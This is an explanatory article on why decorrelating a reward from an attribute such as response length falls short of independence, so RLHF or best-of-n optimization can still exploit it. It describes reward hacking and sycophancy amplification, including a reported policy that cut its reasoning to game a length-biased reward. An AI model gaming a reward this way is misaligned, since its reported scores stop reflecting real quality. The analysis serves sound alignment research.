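# Why Zero Correlation Is Not Independence When a Policy Is Optimized Against a Debiased Reward

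## What is the difference between zero correlation and independence?

Two quantities have zero correlation when there is no straight-line trend between them. They are independent when knowing the value of one does not change the probability distribution of the other. Independence implies zero correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and one can even determine the other completely. This difference matters when developers train a language model to maximize a debiased reward, which is a numerical reward edited until it no longer correlates with some unwanted attribute, such as the length of a response or the sex of the person it describes.

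### Reward models, policies and response length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that human annotators have compared. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, also use, the probability that response a beats response b is

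P(a beats b) = σ(score of a − score of b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so only differences within a prompt enter the formula.

The policy is the language model being trained. It starts as a copy of a reference policy, and training raises its expected score while penalizing departures from that reference, with the penalty weighted by a number β. A small β means strong optimization, so t = 1/β measures optimization strength. Best-of-n is a cruder way to optimize that needs no training. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

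Reward hacking occurs when a policy's reward rises but the quality of its output does not. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a case where the reward was a learned estimate of whether an answer is correct, with a length bias. The policy stopped reasoning and shortened its responses by 73% within 100 training steps. The gap between its reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70, and validation accuracy fell 17 points by step 100 and 32 by step 230.

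More often, the bias is towards long responses. Li and colleagues trace this to annotators being instructed to prefer more informative responses, which tend to have more words, so a reward model can learn to reward word count instead of information. The bias persists in recent models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of 0.369 and 0.267 on RewardBench2 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models that it describes as trained to have no length bias. Some of this correlation may be appropriate, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

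### Four degrees of "unrelated"

Write X for the attribute of a randomly drawn response, say its length, and Y for its score. Their covariance is

cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y],

where E denotes an average over the responses. Covariance is positive when longer responses tend to score above average and negative when they tend to score below it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

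cor(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X)·sd(Y)).

Mean independence asks for more. The score is mean independent of the attribute when its average is the same at every attribute value:

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y] for every x.

Independence concerns the whole distribution, including its spread and its tails:

P(X in A and Y in B) = P(X in A)·P(Y in B) for all sets of values A and B.

A fixed distribution has a fixed average, so independence implies mean independence. Mean independence in turn implies zero covariance, because E[XY] = E[X·E[Y | X]] = E[X]·E[Y]. Neither implication runs backwards. (Conditional independence, the fourth notion, needs a third variable and comes in with prompts.)

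Two variables can have zero correlation without being independent. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and let Y = X². X could represent length relative to what is typical (short, medium or long), and Y the score. Then E[X] = 0 and E[XY] = E[X³] = 0, so the covariance is zero. But X determines Y, and P(X = 0 and Y = 0) is 1/3, where independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The score is not mean independent of length either, since its average is 1 for short and long and 0 for medium. If Y = −X² instead, the covariance is still zero and the score peaks at medium length, which is a plausible shape for a real reward.

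Mean independence is not symmetric. In the same example, X is mean independent of Y because the average of X is 0 whether Y is 0 or 1.

A score can also have the same average at every value of the attribute and still depend on it. Tarłowski (2024), in *Conditional uncorrelation equals independence*, gives a textbook example. Let X be a standard normal variable, toss a fair coin, and set Y = X on heads and Y = −X on tails. The average of Y is zero at every value of X, but Y always has the same absolute value as X. If Y is the score and X is the attribute, the most extreme scores all occur at extreme attribute values, and a procedure that searches for the highest scores will end up at those values.

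Each of these averages is computed over a particular collection of responses. The audit distribution is a fixed collection that developers use to check a reward, while the policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that the optimized policy produces. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward's measured linear reliance on a feature depends on both the reward and the distribution, so it generally changes when the distribution changes.

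### Witness functions

In the X² example, squaring X reveals the dependence. With f(X) = X² and g(Y) = Y, the covariance of f(X) and g(Y) is the variance of X², which is 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. A transformation that turns a hidden dependence into nonzero covariance is called a witness function. For the coin-toss pair, squaring both variables reveals the dependence.

Two variables X and Y are independent if and only if cov(f(X), g(Y)) = 0 for every pair of bounded, continuous functions f and g. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) cite this theorem from Jacod and Protter in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*. To see why it holds, let f be 1 when X falls in a set A and 0 otherwise, and define g the same way for Y and a set B. The covariance is then P(X in A and Y in B) − P(X in A)·P(Y in B), and X and Y are independent by definition when this is zero for all A and B. These functions are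 not continuous, but continuous functions can approximate them as closely as needed.

The weaker conditions also require f(X) and g(Y) to have zero covariance, but for fewer choices of f and g. Zero covariance between X and Y requires this only for f(X) = X and g(Y) = Y. Mean independence of the score keeps g(Y) = Y but requires it for every bounded function f. Independence requires it for all bounded functions f and g.

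Tarłowski proves a version that uses thresholds instead of exotic functions. If two variables X and Y with finite averages are dependent, there are thresholds t and s such that their covariance is nonzero among the cases with X ≥ t and Y ≥ s, even if it is zero over all the data. In the X² example, dropping the short responses leaves only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the correlation rises from 0 to 1.

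Checking every function always fails as a test of independence on a finite sample. If all the sampled lengths differ, a continuous curve can pass through any set of scores, so some f(X) will match Y perfectly even if the variables are unrelated. Gretton and colleagues therefore limit the functions to a class that is rich enough to expose any dependence in principle, but restricted enough that its covariances can be estimated from data. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the test then has to assume any dependence is reasonably smooth.

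Debiasing methods differ in which functions they check. Decorrelation checks only the attribute and the score themselves, which is why Li and colleagues object to penalties on the correlation coefficient. Linear concept erasure edits a network's representation, the vector of internal activations from which it computes the score, so that no linear function of that vector covaries with the attribute. Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation and alters the representation until the prediction fails, so it covers the functions that the second network learns. Independence penalties cover a broad class of nonlinear functions of both the attribute and the score. The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, for instance, sums squared covariances over such a class.

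*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) relies on the fact that if a representation is independent of an attribute, so is every function of that representation. Later layers therefore cannot recover the attribute from the representation alone. Zero correlation does not guarantee this. Swapping the roles in the three-point example makes X the representation and X² the attribute. The two are uncorrelated, but a later layer that squares its input recovers the attribute exactly.

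### When zero correlation is enough

One well-known exception is when X and Y each take only two values. Zero covariance then implies independence. If the values are coded as 0 and 1, the covariance is P(X = 1 and Y = 1) − P(X = 1)·P(Y = 1). When this is zero, one cell of the two-by-two table factors, and the row and column totals force the other three to factor too. Any function on two points is a straight line, so no nonlinear witness can detect dependence that covariance misses. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) use this in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups.

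The exception for two binary variables doesn't apply to a reward model, because its score is continuous. If the attribute is binary, such as sex or whether a response contains a bulleted list, zero correlation means only that the two groups have the same average score. This is called mean independence, and it is weaker than full independence because one group's scores can still spread more widely than the other's.

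The other exception is a jointly Gaussian pair, in which every weighted sum of X and Y follows a normal distribution. Covariance describes all the dependence such a pair can have. X and Y can each be normal without being jointly Gaussian. In the coin-toss example both are normal, but their sum is exactly zero half the time, so it is not normally distributed.

There is little reason to expect reward scores to be jointly Gaussian with length or any other feature. Length is a positive count, typically with a long right tail. The score is a nonlinear function of the text, so as length increases, the average score can change nonlinearly and the spread of scores can grow. A pool of responses also mixes easy and hard prompts, and right and wrong answers, and a mixture of Gaussian distributions is generally not Gaussian. Some erasure methods map a representation into a large space of nonlinear features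 and remove only linear dependence there, but Akbari and colleagues point out that this would guarantee independence only if the mapped features were approximately Gaussian.

### Pooled and within-prompt dependence

Everything so far treats the responses as one pool. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable P when they are independent at each of its values:

P(X in A and Y in B | P = p) = P(X in A | P = p)·P(Y in B | P = p) for every p.

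P can be any grouping. *Unlocking the Critic* groups answers by correctness, so the bias is the length trend that remains among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The rest of the correlation with length isn't bias, because a score that tracks correctness will correlate with length whenever correct and incorrect answers differ in length. Subtracting the bias lowered the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one from 0.959 to 0.941.

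For a policy the grouping that matters most is the prompt. Take two prompts, each with a short and a long response:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 asks for a proof | score 1 | score 2 |
| Prompt 2 asks for a date | score 2 | score 1 |

In the pool, short and long responses each score 1 half the time and 2 half the time. Score and length are fully independent there, and no witness function will find anything. Within each prompt, length settles the score. A policy sees the prompt before it answers, so it can write long proofs and short dates and collect 2 every time. (Some of that may be deserved, since a proof needs more words than a date.)

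The cancellation follows from an identity, the law of total covariance:

cov(X, Y) = E[cov(X, Y | P)] + cov(E[X | P], E[Y | P]).

The first term averages the trends within prompts, which can have opposite signs, as in the table. The second compares prompt averages, and it can hide a trend that has the same sign on every prompt. Suppose responses of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 5 and 6, and responses of 300 and 400 words to another score 6.5 and 7.5. The pooled correlation is 0.99. Subtracting 2 from both scores on the second prompt lowers the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but the longer response to each prompt still scores one point higher.

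*Poolwise* (2026) explains that adding or subtracting any function of the prompt alone from a reward leaves every within-prompt comparison and every best-of-n choice unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues note that the optimal policy under the penalty for departing from the reference policy also stays the same. Pooled scores do matter when selecting across prompts, for example by keeping the top 30 percent of a large collection of responses, as *Poolwise* does.

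Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove that a deterministic yes-or-no classifier cannot have zero covariance with a binary attribute within every possible subgroup unless its output is constant or its inputs carry no information about the attribute. Conditioning is therefore limited too, because anyone checking for conditional dependence has to specify the groups beforehand.

In real reward models, a correction that nearly eliminates the pooled correlation between reward and length can leave correlations within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to re-test a published calibration method that removes the length trend from scores after training. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art models all ended with negative correlations, and for three of them the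 correlation was larger in absolute size than before the correction. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations, and for the same four models these were higher than before the correction.

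## How can an optimizer exploit an attribute that does not correlate with the reward?

Optimization makes high-reward responses more common, so an attribute becomes more common when it is over-represented among the highest-reward responses. This can happen even if the attribute has zero correlation with the reward, because two groups of responses can have the same average reward while nearly all of the highest-reward responses belong to one group. A policy trained hard enough will then produce responses almost exclusively from that group.

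### How optimization reweights responses

Take a single prompt. Let A be the attribute of a response and r(y) the debiased reward of response y (these were X and Y in the definitions above). The training objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

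The best policy has a simple form. With t = 1/β, define

π_t(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)) / Z, where Z = E[exp(t·r)].

Here and below, E without a subscript is an average over the reference policy's responses. Solving this definition for r and substituting it into the objective gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_t).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_t. So the optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(t·r). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^t.

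Adding up the probabilities of all responses with attribute value a gives the attribute's new frequency Q(a) in terms of its old frequency P(a):

Q(a) = P(a)·E[exp(t·r) | A = a] / E[exp(t·r)].

An attribute value becomes more common when its responses have a higher average exp(t·r) than responses overall. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

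Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the same result as a covariance. They study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded attribute:

E_Q[A] − E[A] = cov(A, exp(t·r)) / E[exp(t·r)].

Decorrelation sets cov(A, r) to zero, but the change in the attribute A depends on cov(A, exp(t·r)), which can be far from zero. So exp(t·r) acts as a witness function for the reward, meaning it can reveal dependence between A and r that their covariance misses.

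These formulas depend on t and r only through their product t·r, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the optimization strength. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. They also note that removing a bias usually changes the scale of the reward, which changes the effective optimization strength even if β stays fixed.

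### What decorrelation removes

A series in t separates the part of the effect that decorrelation removes from the part it leaves. Consider the function log E[exp(s·A + t·r)]. Its derivative with respect to s, at s = 0, is E[A·exp(t·r)]/E[exp(t·r)], which is the mean of A under the optimized policy. Expanding that in powers of t gives

E_Q[A] = E[A] + t·cov(A, r) + (t²/2)·k(A, r, r) + (t³/6)·k(A, r, r, r) + …

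The coefficients k are joint cumulants, which extend covariance to more than two variables. The first of them is

k(A, r, r) = E[(A − E[A])·(r − E[r])²],

the covariance between the attribute and the squared distance of the reward from its mean. It is positive when responses with a high value of A have more widely spread rewards. If A is 0 or 1 and both groups have the same average reward, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between their reward variances, where p is the share of responses with A = 1. If the variances match too, the t³ term compares the skewness of the two groups.

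Decorrelation removes only the first-order term, the one in t. That term usually dominates under weak optimization, so removing it is worthwhile. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the first-order term predicts. But they warn that a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect under strong optimization.

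When an attribute has more than two values, optimization can still change their frequencies to first order despite zero correlation with the reward. To first order, Q(a) changes by t·P(a)·(E[r | A = a] − E[r]), which is zero for every value a only if the reward is mean independent of the attribute. In the three-point example above, short and long responses score 1 and medium ones score 0. Optimization leaves the average length unchanged by symmetry, but the share of medium responses falls from 0.33 to 0.16 at t = 1 and 0.06 at t = 2.

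### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Even mean independence does not prevent an optimizer from exploiting an attribute. Suppose the reference policy writes short and long responses equally often, and rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 for short responses and 2 for long ones. Reward then has zero correlation with length and with any transformation of length alone, so these correlations do not reveal the dependence.

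For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, E[exp(t·r)] = exp(μt + σ²t²/2). This is exp(t²/2) for short responses and exp(2t²) for long ones. Their ratio is exp(1.5t²), so the share of long responses under the optimized policy is

Q(long) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5t²)).

The share is 0.59 at t = 0.5, 0.82 at t = 1 and 0.998 at t = 2. The series agrees for small t. The variances differ by 3, so k(A, r, r) = 3/4 and the predicted share is 0.5 + 0.375t², which is 0.59 at t = 0.5.

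Making the reward slightly unfavorable to long responses only postpones the problem. If a developer lowers every long response's reward by 1, the ratio becomes exp(1.5t² − t). The share of long responses first falls to 0.46 at t = 1/3, then returns to one half at t = 2/3 and reaches 0.98 at t = 2. The average matters more under weak optimization because its effect on the exponent grows in proportion to t, while the effect of the variance grows in proportion to t².

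### Why pairwise comparisons miss it

Best-of-n selection shows the same effect, except at n = 2. When one response is short and the other long, the difference between their rewards is normal with mean 0, so the long one wins half the time. When both have the same length, selection cannot change it. The share of long responses is therefore still 0.50 at n = 2, but it rises to 0.59 at n = 4, about 0.84 at n = 16 and 0.98 at n = 64.

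This is a problem for evaluation because developers often check reward models on pairs. Here the long response wins half of all pairs that contain one long and one short response, and by the same symmetry the Bradley–Terry win probabilities average one half. The overall win rate between short and long responses therefore can't show that long ones will dominate when the optimizer selects from a larger set.

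For larger n, let F(r) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score r or less. A response with reward r wins a best-of-n draw if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability F(r)^(n−1) when ties are negligible. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by

n·F(r)^(n−1),

a formula that also appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Since F^(n−1) = exp((n − 1)·log F), best-of-n is the same exponential reweighting as before, with log F(r) as the reward and n − 1 as the optimization strength. At n = 2 the weight is proportional to the reward's percentile, and long and short responses have the same average percentile in this example. At n = 64 almost all the weight is on the top few percent, where most responses are long.

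Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this reasoning to correct and incorrect answers. With normal rewards, correct answers can score higher on average and still lose at large n if incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. They estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

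n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 1 between the averages lasts until n is about 7, and a gap of 2 until about 3,000. When the averages are equal, as they are for a decorrelated binary attribute, n* is 1, and nothing delays the effect of the wider spread.

There is evidence that real reward models' scores have unequal spreads across groups of responses. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly using reward models near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance. Equal variance is therefore not a safe default assumption, although the study compared responses by correctness rather than length or style, so it doesn't establish how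 often an unwanted attribute widens the spread.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect outside language models, where employers and universities estimate candidates' quality without bias but less precisely for one group. If true quality has the same distribution in both groups, picking the highest estimates over-represents the group with noisier estimates when fewer than half of the candidates get in and under-represents it when more than half do. The two groups are selected at equal rates only when exactly half get in. In the length example, long responses make up 86 percent of the top tenth of a large pool.

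Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in their model, requiring equal selection rates strictly raises the average true quality of the people selected, because many of the highest estimates in the noisier group are overestimates. This result depends on the extra spread in that group's estimates being noise. If long responses really do vary more in quality, some of the shift towards them is appropriate.

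### Why the correlation comes back

Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(t·r) raises its mean by t·σ² and does not change its variance. At t = 1, the average reward in the length example is therefore 4 for long responses and 1 for short ones. Length and reward were uncorrelated under the reference policy, but their correlation is about 0.53 among the optimized policy's responses.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. As t increases, the rate at which the mean of A changes is exactly the covariance of A and r under the current policy:

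d E_{π_t}[A] / dt = cov_{π_t}(A, r).

Decorrelation sets this rate to zero at t = 0. Once the policy moves, the covariance can change, and further optimization then follows the new trend. *Unlocking the Critic* reports training runs in which policies followed the length dependence that remained after debiasing.

Measuring the new gap and subtracting it doesn't solve the problem. At t = 1 long responses score 3 points higher on average, but subtracting 3 from every long response and training again from the reference policy gives a share of 0.18. The correction is too large because the policy's own responses exaggerate the difference that produced the shift. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents an attribute with A = 1 from becoming more common:

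λ = max(0, (1/t)·log(E[exp(t·r) | A = 1] / E[exp(t·r) | A = 0])).

In the example, λ = 1.5t, so a penalty of 1.5 keeps the share of long responses at one half when t = 1. The same penalty gives a share of 0.41 at t = 0.5 and 0.95 at t = 2. It also makes the correlation between length and the reward about −0.43 under the reference policy, so a reward that keeps the share of long responses unchanged at the intended optimization strength would fail a test for zero correlation.

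### Why independence is enough

Suppose instead that r is independent of A within each prompt under the reference policy. Then the distribution of r is the same at every attribute value, and so is the average of any function of r. In particular,

E[exp(t·r) | A = a] = E[exp(t·r)] for every a,

and the formula for the new frequency reduces to Q(a) = P(a). This holds at every optimization strength for which the averages are finite.

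The proof for best-of-n is nearly identical. The weight n·F(r)^(n−1) depends only on a response's reward, so under independence its average is the same at every attribute value. That average is 1 because the new probabilities must add up to 1, so again Q(a) = P(a). The argument covers any selection rule whose weights depend only on the reward, such as keeping every response above some score.

Optimization also preserves independence. If the joint probability of A and r factors into P(a)·P(r), multiplying it by exp(t·r)/Z changes only the second factor, so reward and attribute remain independent among the optimized policy's responses. A second round of training that starts from the new policy therefore has the same protection. If reward and attribute are only uncorrelated, optimization can make them correlated, as the length example shows.

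Only independence guarantees that attribute frequencies stay unchanged at all optimization strengths. If Q(a) = P(a) for every a and every t in some interval above zero, then the averages E[exp(t·r) | A = a] agree across attribute values throughout the interval. When these averages are finite, their values over the interval determine the distribution of r, so r must have the same distribution for every attribute value. For best-of-n, if the frequencies are unchanged at every n, then all the moments of the percentile F(r) agree across attribute values, which also forces the distributions of r to match if the reward is continuous.

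### Where the guarantee fails

The independence has to be exact, because a difference too rare to show up in a sample can determine the result. Suppose rewards are standard normal for both short and long responses, except that one long response in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 20. The average rewards for short and long responses then differ by only 0.00002, and an audit of 10,000 responses has about a 0.5 percent chance of including a faulty one. At t = 0.5 the fault has little effect, and the share of long responses is 0.505. At t = 1 the faulty responses have a total weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 485, compared with about 1.6 for all other long responses, and the share of long responses rises to 0.997.

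The fault would barely affect best-of-64, since only about three in 100,000 sets of 64 draws contain a faulty response. Training by trial and error might also miss the fault, because it learns from the responses it samples. A real training run may stop well short of the ideal optimum that the formula for π_t describes. Still, developers cannot count on a fault staying hidden, since a policy that starts producing faulty responses gets very large rewards for them.

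Training may also move the policy toward responses on which nobody has checked the reward. In principle, π_t only reweights responses that the reference policy can produce, but some of these are so unlikely that in practice no sample contains them. The responses in an audit may also come from different models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in general, a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution doesn't guarantee good behavior on the distribution the optimized policy produces. For edited rewards, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can certify success.

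The guarantee also covers only the attribute that the developers tested. Suppose half of responses are long and, independently, half use bullets. Let A and B indicate these two attributes, and let the reward be A xor B, which is 1 when a response has exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. The reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the response is long, so it is independent of A. It is independent of B for the same reason, but A and B together determine it. At t = 2, the optimized policy produces responses with exactly one of the attributes 88 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, although half of responses are still long and half still use bullets.

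The danger grows when developers add rewards together. Suppose a second reward gives one point for bullets and, like the first, is independent of length. But the sum of the two rewards is always 1 for long responses, while for short ones it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Long and short responses then have the same average total reward but different variances, so this is the unequal-variance problem again. At t = 2, the share of long responses drops from 0.50 to 0.21, even though each reward on its own would pass a perfect test of independence from length.

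### Heavy-tailed reward error

The formulas above assume that E[exp(t·r)] is finite. It is infinite for every t > 0 if the reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If long responses have such a tail and short ones do not, even very weak optimization is unsafe, and the series in t no longer applies.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot bound the average of a heavy-tailed reward, because some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. These policies make extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference policy, for x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 to the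 average, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses adds the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003.

If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They note that other policies also earn high reward, so whether training produces one of these depends on how the training is done.

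They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. Write the reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. If both have light tails, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality increases without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one counterexample, V is standard normal, and X has mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the reward threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it tends to 0, the same as with no selection. This works like the length example, with quality as the attribute. Mediocre responses have the widest spread of rewards, so they supply the highest ones.

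The relation between error and quality can matter as much as the tail of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error, meaning the discrepancy between a goal and its measure, determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that this error is independent of the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the goal's expected value to about a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to about a sixteenth when it is 5.

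Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that a vanishing correlation can be harmless. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, the correlation between goal and measure tends to zero among the highest-scoring cases, but the goal keeps rising.

So far there is little evidence that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models on random text, and one of them also on 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high reward, but the text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Earlier research had found that true quality eventually falls as a policy optimizes a learned reward, so they suggest that this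 happens because error and quality are dependent.

However, a reward that is light-tailed on one scale can be heavy-tailed on another. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the size of each reward to a power such as 8 and keep its sign. This preserves the ranking of every pair of responses, so ranking accuracy and best-of-n choices stay the same. But it turns a normally distributed reward into a heavy-tailed one, for which the KL-penalized objective has no finite optimum.

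They recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely. The optimal weights are proportional to (r − c)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold c and zero below it, so they grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the gain in average reward bounded at a fixed divergence for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their training experiments with artificially heavy tails, higher values of α also gave a steadier relation between the training reward and the score from a stronger reward model.

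The attribute's frequency still changes when the reward is bounded, because the weights still favor the group with more high scores. In the length example with α = 2, the share of long responses is 0.67 when the threshold c equals the average reward of 0, and 0.95 when c is 2.

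## What remains after correlation is penalized away?

Penalizing the correlation between a score and an attribute removes the straight-line trend, but a curved trend can remain, and the spread and tails of the scores can still vary with the attribute. Several years before the first decorrelated reward models, researchers in fair machine learning found classifiers that satisfied a covariance constraint exactly and still accepted two groups at very different rates. Developers of reward models later adopted nearly the same constraint, with response length in place of sex or race.

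### Covariance constraints on classifiers

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports an "80%-rule" for hiring, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, looked for a way to train classifiers that satisfy such a rule. Acceptance rates are awkward to optimize because they jump whenever a person crosses the decision boundary. Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no decision with the signed distance d(x) from the boundary, which is positive for people the classifier accepts. If z is the attribute and z̄ its average, the covariance over N people is

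cov(z, d) ≈ (1/N)·Σ (zᵢ − z̄)·d(xᵢ).

Training then minimizes the usual prediction loss subject to −c ≤ cov(z, d) ≤ c, where a smaller c means a stricter constraint. A second version minimizes the absolute covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a chosen fraction. For a linear classifier both problems are convex, so an optimizer can solve them reliably. The finished classifier doesn't need sex or race as an input, because z is used only during training.

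*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with two groups, this covariance is a positive constant times the difference between the groups' average distances. Zero covariance therefore makes the averages equal, but not necessarily the acceptance rates, because zero covariance would guarantee independence if both variables were binary, but the distance is continuous.

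Suppose everyone in group A has a score of +1, while in group B 90 percent have −1 and 10 percent have +19. Both groups average +1, so the covariance is zero. But the classifier accepts all of group A and only 10 percent of group B.

If every score is now lowered by 2, the classifier accepts nobody from group A and still accepts 10 percent of group B. The covariance is still zero, because adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with another. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves in general that the constraint doesn't restrict the classifier's intercept, even though the intercept can determine which group gets accepted.

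Equal acceptance rates do not guarantee that the covariance is approximately zero in a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues also state that they do. Suppose half of one group scores +1 and half −1, while half of another scores +9 and half −1. The acceptance rates are equal, but the average scores are 0 and 4, so the covariance is not zero. Zero covariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal acceptance.

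If these scores were rewards for two equally common kinds of response, optimization would favor group B, which the classifier mostly rejects. With the original scores, group B's share rises from 0.50 to 0.57 at t = 0.1 and to 0.999 at t = 0.5. The exponential weight depends heavily on how far above zero a score lies, which makes no difference to a classifier with a threshold at zero.

### How often the constraint fails on real data

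Yao and colleagues collect several published counterexamples. Bendekgey and Sudderth showed that adding one extreme point to a synthetic dataset greatly shifted the decision boundary. Radovanović and colleagues found that fairness constraints and penalties could produce unfair classifiers on two standard datasets, Adult (predicting income) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending).

Yao and colleagues trace the problem to points far from the decision boundary, which strongly affect an average distance but count only once each in an acceptance rate. In their tests, such points made up 7.6 percent of Adult, 5.1 percent of COMPAS and 0.8 percent of Bank Marketing, a dataset about who subscribes to a deposit. Almost all of these points were on the accepting side.

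Flexible classifiers make this worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset. When regularization was weak, tightening the covariance constraint had no effect on the gap in acceptance rates. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing its scores for a few selected people, which barely affects accuracy or acceptance rates. A reward model built on a large language model is far more flexible than these classifiers, so it is at least as able to satisfy the constraint this way.

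One fix is to replace the distance d with a bounded function of it. Yao and colleagues use the sigmoid σ(w·d), which is close to 0 for clear rejections and close to 1 for clear acceptances. In the example with scores of +1, −1 and +19, the true acceptance gap is 0.90. The difference between the groups' average sigmoid values is 0.39 at w = 1 and 0.87 at w = 4. A very large w brings this difference even closer to the true gap but makes training harder, because the sigmoid is then almost flat away from the boundary.

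The table gives their results for linear classifiers. Each cell shows the absolute difference in acceptance rates, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | Covariance penalty | Sigmoid penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.182 (83.8%) | 0.060 (81.0%) | 0.029 (80.5%) |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.192 (91.0%) | 0.037 (89.2%) | 0.014 (88.9%) |
| COMPAS, race | 0.281 (66.6%) | 0.039 (63.6%) | 0.030 (62.7%) |

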